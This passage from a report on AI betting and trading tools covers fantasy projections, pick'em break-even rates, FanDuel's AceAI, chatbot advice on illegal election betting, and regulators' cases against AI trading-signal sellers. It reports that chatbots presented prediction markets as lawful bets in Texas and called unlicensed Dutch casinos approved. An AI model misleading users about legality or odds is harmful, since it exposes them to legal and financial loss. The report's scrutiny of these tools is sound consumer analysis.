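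To produce a range, the system fitted 24 probability distributions to each player's past and projected scores, kept the one that fitted best and drew 1,000 simulated scores from it. The app showed the curve and marked the 15th and 85th percentiles, so about 70% of scores should fall between the two marks. For the players projected at 14.2 and 13.8, a normal distribution would put the marks at about 7 and 21 points for both, and a manager who saw the two ranges would know that the choice hardly mattered.

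The projections had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 6.78 points. Baughman and colleagues found that 71% of scores came within 7 points of the projection and 88% within 10.

The tool showed a range of possible scores but may have understated the risk of a bad week. Baughman and colleagues write that 83% of players were within the "high score range" and 71% within the "low score range". If that means 83% scored below the upper mark and 71% scored above the lower one, both figures should have been 85%. On that reading, 29% of players scored below the lower mark instead of the intended 15%, and only 54% scored between the two marks instead of 70%.

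The paper's boom forecasts also sound much more reliable when near misses count as successes. The boom classifier was 67% accurate and the bust classifier 55%, but Baughman and colleagues report that 90% of the players predicted to boom "either boomed or were close to boom".

ESPN's fantasy football game has about 14 million users, according to Tech Brew's *On the field with IBM's fantasy football operation* (2025). The app shows boom and bust probabilities and grades proposed trades, and IBM has added a weekly AI-written scouting report. Kameryn Stanhouse, who manages IBM's sports partnerships, said the partnerships let consumers try technology from a company many people don't know or still think of as a computer brand. IBM therefore benefits if the tools look impressive, even though it isn't selling tips to fantasy managers.

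### Break-even rates in pick'em contests

Pick'em contests bring fantasy sports much closer to betting. The operator sets a line for each athlete, such as 65.5 receiving yards, and the customer predicts whether each result will be higher or lower. In the standard contest at PrizePicks, a large operator, every pick must be right. PrizePicks' *Payouts Explained* lists a payout of three times the entry fee for two correct picks. If both have the same chance *p* and don't affect each other, the customer breaks even when

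3*p*² = 1,

which gives a *p* of 57.7%. Stokastic's *Kalshi Vs PrizePicks* (2026) reaches the same figure and points out that PrizePicks shows customers a multiplier and hides the probability behind it. A bettor at odds of 1.909 needs only 52.4%.

| Picks, all correct | Payout | Break-even rate per pick | Average return at 50% | Average return at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3x | 57.7% | -25% | -6% |
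| 3 | 5x | 58.5% | -37.5% | -12% |
| 4 | 10x | 56.2% | -37.5% | -2% |
| 5 | 20x | 54.9% | -37.5% | +10% |
| 6 | 37.5x | 54.7% | -41% | +16% |

Another PrizePicks page, *Payouts*, lists a payout of six times the entry fee for three correct picks, which would lower the break-even rate to 55%. PrizePicks also reduces some payouts when a customer combines players from the same game. Customers therefore need to check the multiplier on their own entry.

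A win rate that sounds good in an advertisement may be too low for the contest a customer enters. Followers of a tipster who wins 56% of the time would make a 6.9% profit at odds of 1.909, but would lose 6% if they used the same tips in two-pick contests. Turtle +EV Labs reports a 56.5% win rate for its player picks, and even if customers could match that, they would lose 4% in those contests.

Five-pick and six-pick contests offer skilled players a better return, but they magnify any error in the forecasts. If an app gives five picks a 60% chance each, the entry's expected profit appears to be 56%. If the true chances are 55%, the expected profit is less than 1%. Tools that combine several projections, such as Rithmm's "Combination Analyzer" and bookmakers' own assistants, are only as reliable as the probabilities they use. Luck also has a larger effect, because a tipster who gets 56% of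 picks right wins a five-pick entry only about one time in 18. Someone who follows that tipster has about a 10% chance of losing all of their first 40 entries.

PrizePicks also offers a format called Flex Play, which still pays something when one or two picks are wrong. For three picks, PrizePicks lists payouts of 2.25 times the fee if all are right and 1.25 times if two are right. This makes losing the whole fee less likely but raises the break-even rate to 59.1%.

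### The reply that these are research aids

Many sellers say they help with research but don't guarantee winners. Rithmm tells customers that they make the final decision, and Turtle +EV Labs describes its value as "a transparent, auditable process and tools, not a promise". BettingPros says its content is for entertainment only, but in the same listing it invites customers to "start turning data into dollars". Gold told VICE that amateur bettors find a 4% annual return unexciting because they want to turn $10 into a million.

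This reply is reasonable for a tool that compares bookmakers' odds or shows a probability for the customer to assess. It is a weak defence of BetGPT's 80% win rate or Monster.bet's "proven winning record". Those are claims about past results, so their accuracy doesn't depend on what the customer does with the tips, and a disclaimer about future results doesn't correct them if they are misleading.

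Professional bettors use AI as a research aid. Edelstein (2026), in *Two Kinds Of Bettors*, interviewed several who said it had made them much faster. Justin Herzig, who founded a prediction-market tool, used AI to test a theory about golf on nearly 120,000 rounds by more than 1,800 players. Research that once took him weeks now takes hours. After checking the results against recent rounds, he saw a signal among 5% to 8% of the golfers.

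Faster research also creates more chances to find patterns that aren't there. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 90 of 1,800 golfers would show a signal by luck even if the theory were false. A rate of 8% would be hard to explain by luck. Herzig may have used a stricter threshold, and he can test his theory again on new tournaments, but a subscriber who receives only the resulting tip can't.

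Jack Andrews, a professional bettor who co-founded the betting-tools company Unabated, told Edelstein that AI is "not an oracle, it's an intern". He advises bettors to supply the data themselves and to avoid questions if they don't already know what the answer should look like, because the AI can get those wrong without warning. Edelstein then asked ChatGPT three questions about baseball and American football. Each took about an hour and produced an analysis of hundreds or thousands of games, with Brier scores and significance tests. Edelstein, who covers the gambling industry, wrote that he couldn't tell what the statistics meant.

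## FanDuel's AceAI and other assistants that lead to a bet

FanDuel, a leading American bookmaker, has a chatbot called AceAI in its betting app. Customers can ask it for sports statistics and have it fill in a bet slip. Unlike the companies that sell tips by subscription, FanDuel takes its customers' bets itself.

### What AceAI does

FanDuel launched AceAI in early 2025 for about 1% of its customers. At first it covered only the NFL and the NBA, the top American football and basketball leagues. According to Daily Racing Form, customers could, for example, ask how many points LeBron James had scored in his last three games, or request a parlay of Lamar Jackson to score a touchdown and Jayson Tatum to make at least six assists. AceAI would assemble the parlay in the chat. Jon Sadow, who led its development, said that FanDuel's data would help customers "make educated decisions".

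According to FanDuel's *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026), a presentation for the Massachusetts gambling regulator, AceAI gives customers statistics for their research and turns their requests into bet slips. The company says it designed AceAI "not to provide any bet guidance, recommendations, advice" or anything else that would tell a customer to make a specific bet.

FanDuel's marketing emphasizes confidence more. Its press release for the new NFL season, *New Rewards Club gives customers' value for their loyalty* (2026), promotes "confidence-building tools to assist with bet building", including an "Ask AceAI" tab that FanDuel planned to add to its pages about individual players later in the season.

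AceAI had answered 158,000 queries by the time FanDuel added soccer for the 2026 World Cup, according to HelloRookie's *FanDuel's AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries With Soccer Coverage Added*. HelloRookie, which promotes FanDuel's sign-up offers, calls this genuine adoption. But FanDuel has roughly seven million customers, so even if every query came from a different customer, only about 2% of them had tried AceAI.

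### How parlays multiply the margin

Each outcome in a parlay is called a leg. When the legs don't affect each other, as with Jackson's touchdown and Tatum's assists, the bookmaker multiplies their odds together, which also compounds its advantage. The table assumes that every leg has a 50% chance of winning and odds of 1.909.

| Legs | Combined odds | Chance of winning | Average return per $100 staked |
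|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.909 | 1 in 2 | $95.50 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 1 in 4 | $91 |
| 4 | 13.28 | 1 in 16 | $83 |
| 6 | 48.4 | 1 in 64 | $76 |
| 8 | 176 | 1 in 256 | $69 |

A customer loses an average of 45 cents on a $10 single bet and $1.70 on a $10 four-leg parlay.

Betting $10 on this parlay gives the same chance of the same payout as betting $10 on the first leg and staking everything on the next leg after each win, so the parlay carries no extra charge. It costs more than a single bet because the bookmaker's margin applies up to four times. A bettor's advantage compounds in the same way, so the very few bettors who can win 56% of such legs would earn 31% on four-leg parlays, compared with 6.9% on single bets.

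From October 2025 to April 2026, FanDuel's customers in Massachusetts staked $1.36 billion, and the company reported keeping 11.79% of it. The monthly figure ranged from 7.54% to 13.46%. FanDuel's presentation doesn't separate parlays from single bets, but a bookmaker that took only single bets at decimal odds of 1.909 would expect to keep about 4.5%. If customers made only those bets and four-leg parlays, about 58% of the money would have to be on parlays for FanDuel to keep 11.79%. Real bets are more varied, and some single bets have larger margins. Game results also affect the percentage FanDuel keeps, since many customers back the same popular teams and players.

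### Same-game parlays

The legs of a same-game parlay all come from one match, so they often affect each other. For example, if a quarterback throws for more than 300 yards, his main receiver is more likely to gain more than 100. Suppose each has an even chance, but the receiver's chance rises to 70% when the quarterback succeeds. Both then happen 35% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were unrelated. If the bookmaker multiplied two odds of 1.909, customers would make an average profit of almost 28% of their stake.

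Bookmakers therefore have to price the combination as a whole, using their own estimate of how correlated the legs are. At odds of 2.60, the bookmaker would keep 9% of the stakes on this parlay, as it does on an ordinary two-leg parlay. At odds of 2.40, it would keep 16%. A customer would need a good estimate of the correlation to know how much the bookmaker was keeping.

Correlation can also work against the customer. Two running backs on the same team compete for the ball, so a big game for one makes a big game for the other less likely. Someone who multiplies their separate chances will overestimate the chance that both have big games.

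A customer would have to add up the implied probabilities of all 16 combinations to find the margin on a four-leg parlay, which is possible only if FanDuel offers both sides of every leg. An assistant that builds parlays could do this calculation in seconds, but FanDuel doesn't list it among AceAI's functions.

### Why FanDuel gains from more bets and longer parlays

A bookmaker earns an average of 45 cents from a $10 single bet, and $1.25 more if the customer turns it into a four-leg parlay. It therefore loses money when its assistant talks a customer out of betting and gains when the assistant persuades them to choose the parlay, which an independent adviser would have no reason to prefer.

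FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, listed "more intuitive bet building, smarter personalization" as part of its American strategy in its *FLUT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The press release about AceAI also announced a loyalty programme in which customers reach higher reward levels as they bet. These plans show that FanDuel wants customers to bet more, but not that it has tuned AceAI for that purpose.

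If FanDuel kept whichever version of AceAI led to the most bets, the assistant could end up steering users toward betting without anyone intending it. HelloRookie reports that the company hasn't disclosed what share of queries lead to bets, so outsiders can't tell whether AceAI changes how much people stake or how many legs they choose. ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Massachusetts officials are weighing oversight and that a proposed class action accuses FanDuel's rival DraftKings of using AI to target gamblers with promotions.

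FanDuel has a reason to keep its customers from losing too quickly. *FanDuel Q4 Handle Growth Slows, But The Reason Isn't Prediction Markets* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that FanDuel's revenue rose 33% in the last quarter of 2025 although the amount its customers bet hardly grew. Peter Jackson, chief executive of FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, said that some NFL bettors had lost so often that they gave up.

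That reason is compatible with selling parlays. In an average year, someone who bets $10 a week on the four-leg parlay in the table loses about $88 overall but collects about $133 roughly three times. Those wins may keep the customer interested.

### Misleading a customer without a false probability

AceAI can leave a customer with a badly wrong idea of a bet even if everything it writes is true. Suppose a customer looks for receivers who have beaten their yardage line in at least four of their last five games. Among 200 players with an even chance of beating their line in each game, about 38 would have such a record by luck. The customer puts four of them in a parlay and assumes each has an 80% chance of beating their next line.

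By that calculation, the parlay wins 41% of the time, and a $10 stake returns $54 on average. If each player's true chance is 50%, the parlay wins 6% of the time, and the same stake returns $8.30 on average. The bookmaker also knows the recent results and can take them into account when setting the line.

In this example the customer chose what to look for, and FanDuel's descriptions of AceAI don't show that it offers favorable statistics unprompted. But FanDuel decides what its app displays by default. Its player pages now show the last five games, and the company planned to add trends in bets on individual players later in the season.

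FanDuel also doesn't list the whole parlay's chance of winning among AceAI's features. Customers can work out an upper limit on that chance from the odds. American apps usually show odds of 13.28 as +1228, which implies a 7.5% chance before removing the margin. Someone who sees four good recent records and a payout of $133 may never do the calculation.

A parlay that fits a familiar story can also seem more likely to win than it is. Each extra leg adds detail to the story but makes the bet less likely to win. Gottlieb, of DraftKings, told InGame that customers don't want "a giant library of every bet" on a game. He thinks they want bets on headlines they already have in mind, such as a quarterback's comeback season or several receivers scoring in a one-sided win.

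FanDuel's ban on advice should stop AceAI from calling a bet a lock, but a tool that gives no guidance also can't advise a customer to skip a bet.

AceAI may not meet a strict definition of false certainty, because it gives no forecast that could be overconfident. But unlike newspapers, which also print recent results, FanDuel profits from the average bet and can put the statistics next to a bet slip. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to trust AI answers more when the explanations are longer, so the statistics could make customers more confident in a bet. FanDuel hasn't published a comparison of customers who bet with and without AceAI.

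### FanDuel's defence and the evidence for its safeguards

FanDuel describes its sportsbook as entertainment. On this view, $1.70 is a modest price for an afternoon of following four games, and AceAI only saves the customer some searching and tapping. This is a fair defence if the customer knows roughly what the bet costs, but someone who believes the parlay is profitable isn't knowingly paying for entertainment.

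When it launched AceAI, FanDuel said the assistant could detect warning signs of problem gambling in a customer's behaviour, direct the customer to help and alert the employees who monitor for it. FanDuel's *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) says that customers can limit their deposits, stakes, losses and time, and that staff watch for rising stakes, cancelled withdrawals and signs of distress in the app's chat. FanDuel also says it permanently excludes anyone who tells it they have a gambling problem.

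A tool called Real-Time Check-In uses machine learning to spot deposits that don't fit a customer's usual pattern. It first asks the customer to review the amount. If the deposit departs further from the pattern, the customer must lower it or set a limit before continuing.

Flutter, which owns FanDuel and other gambling brands, spent $158 million on responsible gambling in 2025, equal to 2.3% of FanDuel's revenue that year. The letter to Congress lists the company's measures but gives no figures on whether they reduce harm.

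FanDuel's My Spend dashboard shows customers their betting history. According to Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Debuts Real-Time Deposit Alerts To Promote Responsible Gaming*, about 3.5 million people, half of FanDuel's customers, used it during one NFL season. Cory Fox, a FanDuel executive, cited internal data showing that these customers were more likely to set limits and reduce harmful behaviour. People who check their spending may already be more careful, so the data don't prove that the dashboard changed anyone's behaviour.

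Far fewer customers use the tools that restrict betting than use My Spend. In the third quarter of 2025, FanDuel reported that 28.5% of active users in Massachusetts used My Spend and 4.2% used a deposit limit. In its next report, 41.9% used My Spend, 4.5% used a deposit limit and 0.6% had a limit on their wagers. Part of the rise in My Spend use came from a prize draw, which FanDuel says helped raise use of its tools to a record in December.

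In October 2026, as lawmakers asked about its treatment of high-spending customers, FanDuel emphasised that its customers make small bets and bet infrequently, according to Covers' *FanDuel Shares Betting Data Amid Marketing Scrutiny* (2026). Such averages reveal little about the heaviest bettors. Small stakes and spending limits also don't show that customers understand their bets, since someone who stays within every limit can still think a 6% chance is 41%.

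### Assistants that recommend or place bets

Other companies have gone further than FanDuel. In July 2026, the bookmaker BetCris launched an assistant on WhatsApp that gives personalised recommendations and takes bets by text or voice, according to iGB's *Can conversational betting become iGaming's next growth channel?* (2026). BetCris has the same financial interest as FanDuel but not its ban on advice.

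FairPlay Sports Media's *Premium Insight AI* is a tool that publishers can build into their articles. It looks for bets that its models estimate to be profitable, but the company says it isn't a tipping product. FairPlay bans absolute claims and any wording that suggests a guarantee. Yet it also advertises "true-probability signals", even though a model can only estimate the probability. A reader told that a bet's true probability is 60% may mistake the estimate for a fact, even if the page never uses the word "guaranteed".

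Sire, a start-up described in *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, uses AI agents that place bets themselves. After a tennis player serves an ace, for instance, an agent can bet faster than a person could that the next serve will also be an ace. Speed helps only if the bookmaker is slow to change its odds. Sire's customers buy shares in a wide range of bets and split any profits, so they need to know the whole pool's record, including losses and fees. The agents pay from a cryptocurrency wallet because they have limited access to bank accounts. Another company, Zilliqa, abandoned a horse-racing agent because coordinating the agent, the wallets and the betting sites took too long.

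### General chatbots and illegal betting

General chatbots also tell people where they can bet. For *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok ten times each. They posed as someone in Austin who wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the current odds and where to place the bet. Betting on elections is a crime in Texas and 31 other states.

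In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market, usually Kalshi or Polymarket. In 37, it presented the market as a lawful way to bet, sometimes adding that the law was unsettled. Fewer than half of the answers to the person who wanted to bet mentioned Texas's ban on election betting, although every answer mentioned it when the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether such betting was legal there.

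Despite the ban, the law is unsettled. Prediction market operators argue that federal regulation overrides state gambling laws, and courts have disagreed about similar sports contracts. A chatbot that explained this dispute would be accurate. Prem and Kshirsagar object that the Texas law is ordinarily assumed to apply until a court rules otherwise.

Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok, which could make those companies' chatbots more likely to mention them. But partnerships can't be the whole explanation. The chatbots directed the user to a market in all but two runs, so ChatGPT and Claude, which aren't among those partners, must each have done so at least eight times out of ten.

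The person in this test had already decided to bet, so the results don't show that chatbots tempt people who hadn't considered it. The results also concern legality rather than forecasting, and quoting a market's odds may be a reasonable way to estimate a candidate's chances. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* describes a study in which chatbots presented unlicensed casinos as approved by the KSA, the Dutch gambling regulator. That is false certainty about a casino's legal status, which a customer can check with the regulator before betting, unlike the probability of a parlay.

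## AI trading signals and the cases against their sellers

In the United States, sellers of trading signals answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for advice about shares and other securities, and to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for advice about futures, other derivatives and much of the currency trading that companies offer to the public. Both regulators have brought cases over false claims about AI, but those cases were about whether the AI or the trading existed, so neither regulator had to decide how much certainty a seller could claim for a real forecast.

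### Mirror Trading International

Mirror Trading International (MTI), a South African company, told customers that an AI "bot" traded currencies for them. They could join with as little as $100 in bitcoin. MTI claimed profits of 10% a month, which would turn $100 into $314 in a year, and said it had had only one losing day. A trader who makes money on 90% of days has about a 3% chance of having at most one losing day in 50.

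The US District Court for the Western District of Texas found in its *Order for Final Judgment by Default* (2023) that MTI took at least 29,421 bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States and others elsewhere. The bitcoin was worth more than $1.7 billion at the end of March 2021. Only about 6% of it reached the trading account, which lost money overall. No bot was trading successfully, and MTI's founder, Cornelius Steynberg, placed many of the trades from a phone.

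MTI had started with human traders. Steynberg told South Africa's financial regulator under oath that the traders did well at first and then lost about 80% in June 2019. MTI then told customers that a new trading system would recover their money, but only if they moved from individual brokerage accounts to a shared one. After the move, customers could no longer watch the trades and had to rely on a web page where MTI reported their daily profits.

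MTI's trading statements came from a practice account that used no real money, and MTI deleted the losing trades. It also paid some customers "profits" out of other customers' deposits and gave bonuses for recruiting new members. A customer who had received a payment could therefore recommend the bot sincerely.

In June 2020, customers complained to the broker that the reported trades didn't match the real ones. The broker blocked the account within days and froze it for suspected fraud in August. Steynberg told customers that MTI was moving to another broker, Trade300, which the court found did not exist. He testified that the Trade300 account was earning 10% a day, a rate that would turn $100 into more than $2 trillion in 250 trading days.

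The court held that Steynberg had violated the fraud provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act, as well as rules on registration and keeping customers' money separate. Quoting an earlier case, it called any guarantee of profit in futures trading "inherently a fraudulent misrepresentation", because nobody can remove the risk. That principle would apply to a real bot too. Steynberg never answered the complaint, so the court accepted the CFTC's account of the facts without a trial.

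The court ordered Steynberg to repay $1,733,838,372 and to pay an equal civil penalty. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023), the penalty was the largest in any CFTC case. *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Consent Order* (2023) describes a separate restitution order that MTI, by then in liquidation, agreed to. These figures are a poor guide to what victims will get back. BehindMLM's *CFTC secures $1.7 billion Mirror Trading International judgment* quotes a term that stops the CFTC from collecting restitution from MTI while US bankruptcy proceedings protect the company.

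### AI Wealth and the WhatsApp clubs

In a December 2025 complaint, the SEC (2025) accused four investment clubs, including AI Wealth and the AI Investment Education Foundation, of using supposedly AI-generated tips to win people's trust. The clubs recruited members through social media advertisements and ran their chats on WhatsApp. They then persuaded members to put money into three cryptocurrency trading platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, which falsely claimed to have government licences.

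The SEC says the platforms were fake and no trading took place on them. The clubs and platforms also offered digital tokens from companies that did not exist. When people tried to withdraw their money, the platforms demanded further fees. The SEC estimates that US investors lost at least $14 million.

Besides the tips used to persuade investors, The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* describes advertisements with deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals, fake professors who commented on the economy, and invented club members who posted doctored screenshots of winning trades. One victim sent more than $1 million in seven transfers and another sent more than $1.4 million, together about a sixth of the $14 million total.

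Members could have checked the tips against share prices before investing, and good results would have reassured them. But even a careful check would not have shown whether the platform was real.

The SEC charged all seven companies under the fraud provisions of the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It asked the court to impose injunctions and penalties on all of them and to make the three platforms hand over their gains. The SEC would have to prove its allegations if the companies contested them.

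### Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia and Global Predictions were registered investment advisers with real products. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", a capability it did not have. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), Delphia admitted to SEC staff in July 2021, about two years before the claims stopped, that it had no algorithm that used client data.

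Delphia may have meant to build the product it described. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing* notes that the SEC accepted this possibility but still treated the statements as false. Delphia's intentions didn't help it, because it had described a plan as a working product.

Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, used a chatbot to recommend how clients should divide their money among investments. The SEC found that it had falsely claimed that it was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and that its platform provided expert AI-driven forecasts.

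PLANADVISER reports that Global Predictions also claimed to have outperformed the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34%, but didn't identify which forecast it meant and couldn't substantiate the figure. A single lucky guess can produce such a number. If an economy grows by 3%, a forecaster who predicted 2.34% has an error 34% smaller than one who predicted 2%. Advertising that one result as a general advantage would be false certainty even if the arithmetic were correct.

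The SEC found that Delphia and Global Predictions had violated the Investment Advisers Act and its Marketing Rule, which bans untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. One of the provisions it used, section 206(2), applies whether a firm misleads clients deliberately or through negligence. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and the SEC censured both and ordered them to stop the violations. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, which come from settled SEC orders, not a court ruling.

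These penalties did not depend on whether clients lost money or the recommendations were good. If Delphia had fed its clients' data into a useless algorithm, its claim to use the data would have been true. The SEC would then have had to challenge the claim that the algorithm could pick winners early, which is much harder to disprove.

### IM Mastery Academy's earnings claims

IM Mastery Academy sold trading courses, so the case against it wasn't about AI. But the settlement contains an unusually detailed rule on claims about trading profits.

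In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the state of Nevada accused the company of using false or baseless earnings claims to sell the courses and similar claims to recruit customers as salespeople. The business had taken in more than $1.2 billion since 2018. Its promoters targeted young people and posted pictures of expensive cars and homes, which they said trading profits and sales commissions had paid for.

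The case relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, as well as laws on telemarketing and online subscriptions and Nevada's consumer law. In May 2026, the five main defendants agreed to a $795.8 million judgment without admitting or denying the allegations. They would hand over assets worth nearly $90 million, about 11% of the judgment, and the FTC would suspend the rest unless they had lied about their finances. The settlement needed a judge's signature to take effect.

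The FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) bans these defendants from selling trading courses or investment opportunities. If they sell anything else, they may make an earnings claim only with written evidence that the earnings are typical for similar customers, and they must show that evidence to any buyer who asks.

The order defines an earnings claim broadly. Describing one profitable trade counts, even a hypothetical one, and so does claiming that profits are likely or are the "mathematical" result of a strategy. Under this standard, a signal seller couldn't advertise the profits in its own account if subscribers typically earned less because they bought later at worse prices. But the order binds only the people and companies in the case.

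### What advisers may show about hypothetical results

A genuine signal service is most likely to have trouble with the rules on back-tests. The SEC's Marketing Rule treats back-tests, model portfolios and projected returns as hypothetical performance. An SEC-registered adviser may advertise such results only if it has policies designed to keep them relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. It must also explain the assumptions and risks.

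In practice, this keeps most hypothetical results out of advertising to the general public, because an adviser can't know whether a back-test suits everyone who might see it. Davis Polk and PLANADVISER discuss the case against Global Predictions, which had shown hypothetical performance on YouTube.

The Marketing Rule also requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing that they can substantiate their factual claims if the SEC asks. Thomson Reuters reports that Global Predictions couldn't produce documents to support its claim to be the first regulated AI adviser. That claim was either true or false when the firm made it. A statement that a share has a 70% chance of rising is harder to classify as a factual claim, because it is a prediction.

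In an exception that matters for AI products, the rule's limits on hypothetical performance don't cover interactive tools that let investors run their own simulations of how likely various outcomes are. The adviser must describe the method and its limitations and tell users that the outcomes are hypothetical, but doesn't have to show that the tool's probabilities are calibrated.

The CFTC, by contrast, allows sellers to show simulated results to any audience if they include a warning. Its rule 4.41 applies to people who give paid advice about futures and similar products. The standard warning says that the results don't represent actual trading, that the seller designed the strategy with the benefit of hindsight, and that no account is likely to achieve similar results merely because the simulation did.

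Advisers must display this text prominently. The eCFR's continuously updated *Commodity Pool Operators and Commodity Trading Advisors* requires such warnings to appear in bold capital letters. The CFTC's *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) adds that the warning must be right next to the results. A warning on the cover page isn't enough, and a document with results on several pages may need to repeat it.

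The warning has a serious gap because it omits how many strategies the seller tried. Sellers attach the same text to a single back-test as to the best of 500.

Rule 4.41 also bans misleading advertisements in general, and the CFTC has listed examples since 1981. An adviser may not mention only its winning trades if it also recommended losing ones, or choose results from an unrepresentative period. It also may not advertise possible profits without fairly presenting possible losses, or publish predictions that "have no reasonable basis in fact". The last of these comes closest to a ban on false certainty, but the CFTC's list doesn't define a reasonable basis, so a seller with a flattering back-test could argue that it had one.

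Some sports tips could fall under the same rule. The CFTC regulates the Kalshi exchange and treats the contracts traded there as derivatives. A seller who shows simulated profits from trading contracts on a match there might therefore need the warning, but would not need it for simulated profits from betting on the same match with a bookmaker. This could change, because the law on sports contracts is unsettled.

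### Impersonal advice and *Lowe v. SEC*

Many signal services don't have to follow the SEC's rules for advisers because the Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court explained the scope of this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

The SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's investment advice company after courts convicted him of offences that included taking a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended shares, and the SEC tried to stop him, though it hadn't shown that anything in them was false. The Supreme Court ruled in Lowe's favour because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, contained what the Court considered genuine commentary, and came out on a regular schedule.

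A service that sends all its subscribers the same list of shares every morning probably meets these conditions. A chatbot that asks about a customer's savings and then recommends investments does not, because its advice is personal. Alerts that go out whenever the market moves are a harder case. The Court distinguished regular publications from bulletins that promoters send from time to time, and noted that Lowe's newsletters didn't appear to be timed to market events. A seller paid by a company to promote its shares would also have trouble qualifying, because the commentary has to be disinterested.

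The CFTC similarly exempts advisers who don't manage clients' accounts or tailor advice to their circumstances, but only from registering. Rule 4.41 on advertising and the ban on fraud by trading advisers still apply. The Texas court noted in the MTI case that one part of that ban doesn't require proof of intent. In 2006, three unregistered advisers objected that the advertising rule violated their right to free speech. The CFTC replied that the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

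The exemption is broad, and even the judgment against Steynberg preserved it. The court permanently banned him from trading in CFTC-regulated markets and from registering with the agency, but left exempt activities out of the ban. He could apparently still sell general trading advice, as long as it wasn't fraudulent.

Courts give less free speech protection to trading signals that customers are supposed to follow without thinking. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures, and advertised that customers should follow the signals exactly. A federal appeals court held that requiring the company to register did not violate its free speech rights, because the signals worked like commands to a machine. The same reasoning could apply to AI signals that customers connect directly to their trading accounts.

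### The withdrawn SEC proposal on predictive tools

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check whether each tool put the firm's interests ahead of its customers' and, if it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just tell customers about it.

Suppose a broker earns $2 per trade and tests two versions of an app that sends signals. Customers make ten trades a month with the first version and 30 with the second, and their results before costs are the same. With the second version, the broker earns $40 more per customer each month, and each customer is $40 worse off. The proposed rule would probably have stopped the broker from choosing the second version because it earned more.

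Critics of the SEC's proposal, including some commissioners, argued that it defined technology so broadly that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with more than a dozen other proposals. Brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, and advisers still have a duty of loyalty to their clients.

The proposal addressed conflicts of interest, not the accuracy of a tool's probabilities, so it would have done little about overconfidence that had another cause. It also would not have covered a publisher that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

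### A sincere signal that these rules would miss

A hypothetical start-up has a language model read company news every morning and sells all its subscribers the same daily list of shares for $30 a month. It claims that each share on the list has a 70% chance of rising 5% before it falls 5%, but the true chance is 51%. The founders tested the model on two years in which most shares rose, so they believe the 70% figure and follow the signals themselves.

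Suppose a subscriber puts $1,000 into each of 20 signals a month, each trade gains or loses 5% before costs, and trading costs are 0.2% per trade. If 70% of the signals were right, the subscriber would make an average of $360 a month before the subscription fee. If 51% were right, the subscriber would lose an average of $20 a month on the trades, plus the $30 subscription fee.

The start-up has not done what regulators accused the sellers in the AI cases of doing. The AI exists, the shares are real, and nobody has stolen any money. Since the advice is impersonal and goes out on a regular schedule, the start-up is probably a publisher under *Lowe*. If so, it isn't subject to the Marketing Rule or to section 206(2), under which negligence is enough for liability. The CFTC's rules don't apply because ordinary shares aren't derivatives.

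The main rule left is the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, rule 10b-5. It covers publishers too, but the SEC would have to prove the founders knew their statements were misleading or were reckless about it. An honestly believed prediction isn't usually fraud. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case under a different securities law, that a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out key facts about its basis. A start-up that advertised the 70% without mentioning that it came from a rising market might have a legal problem, especially if the founders understood why that mattered.

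Small changes to the service would bring in stricter rules.

| Change to the service | What would then apply |
|---|---|
| It adjusts the list to each subscriber's savings and goals | Section 206(2), and the Marketing Rule if the firm has to register with the SEC |
| It gives signals for currency futures instead of shares | The CFTC's ban on predictions with no reasonable basis |
| It advertises simulated profits from those futures signals | The CFTC's required warning |
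| It keeps advertising 70% after learning that only 51% of signals win | Rule 10b-5, because the founders no longer believe the claim |

The FTC could act against the original version without proving intent, because it requires advertisers of any product to have evidence for their objective claims.

If the founders keep a proper record, they should soon stop believing in a 70% success rate. Over 200 signals, a service with a true 70% rate would average about 140 winners, and one with a 51% rate would average 102. If the results were independent, a true 70% service would have less than a one in a million chance of producing 102 or fewer winners. Shares often rise and fall together, so in practice the founders would need a longer record that included a falling market. Founders who never count their results could go on believing the 70% figure, although a court might decide that refusing to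 check was reckless.

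## What is known about harm to users

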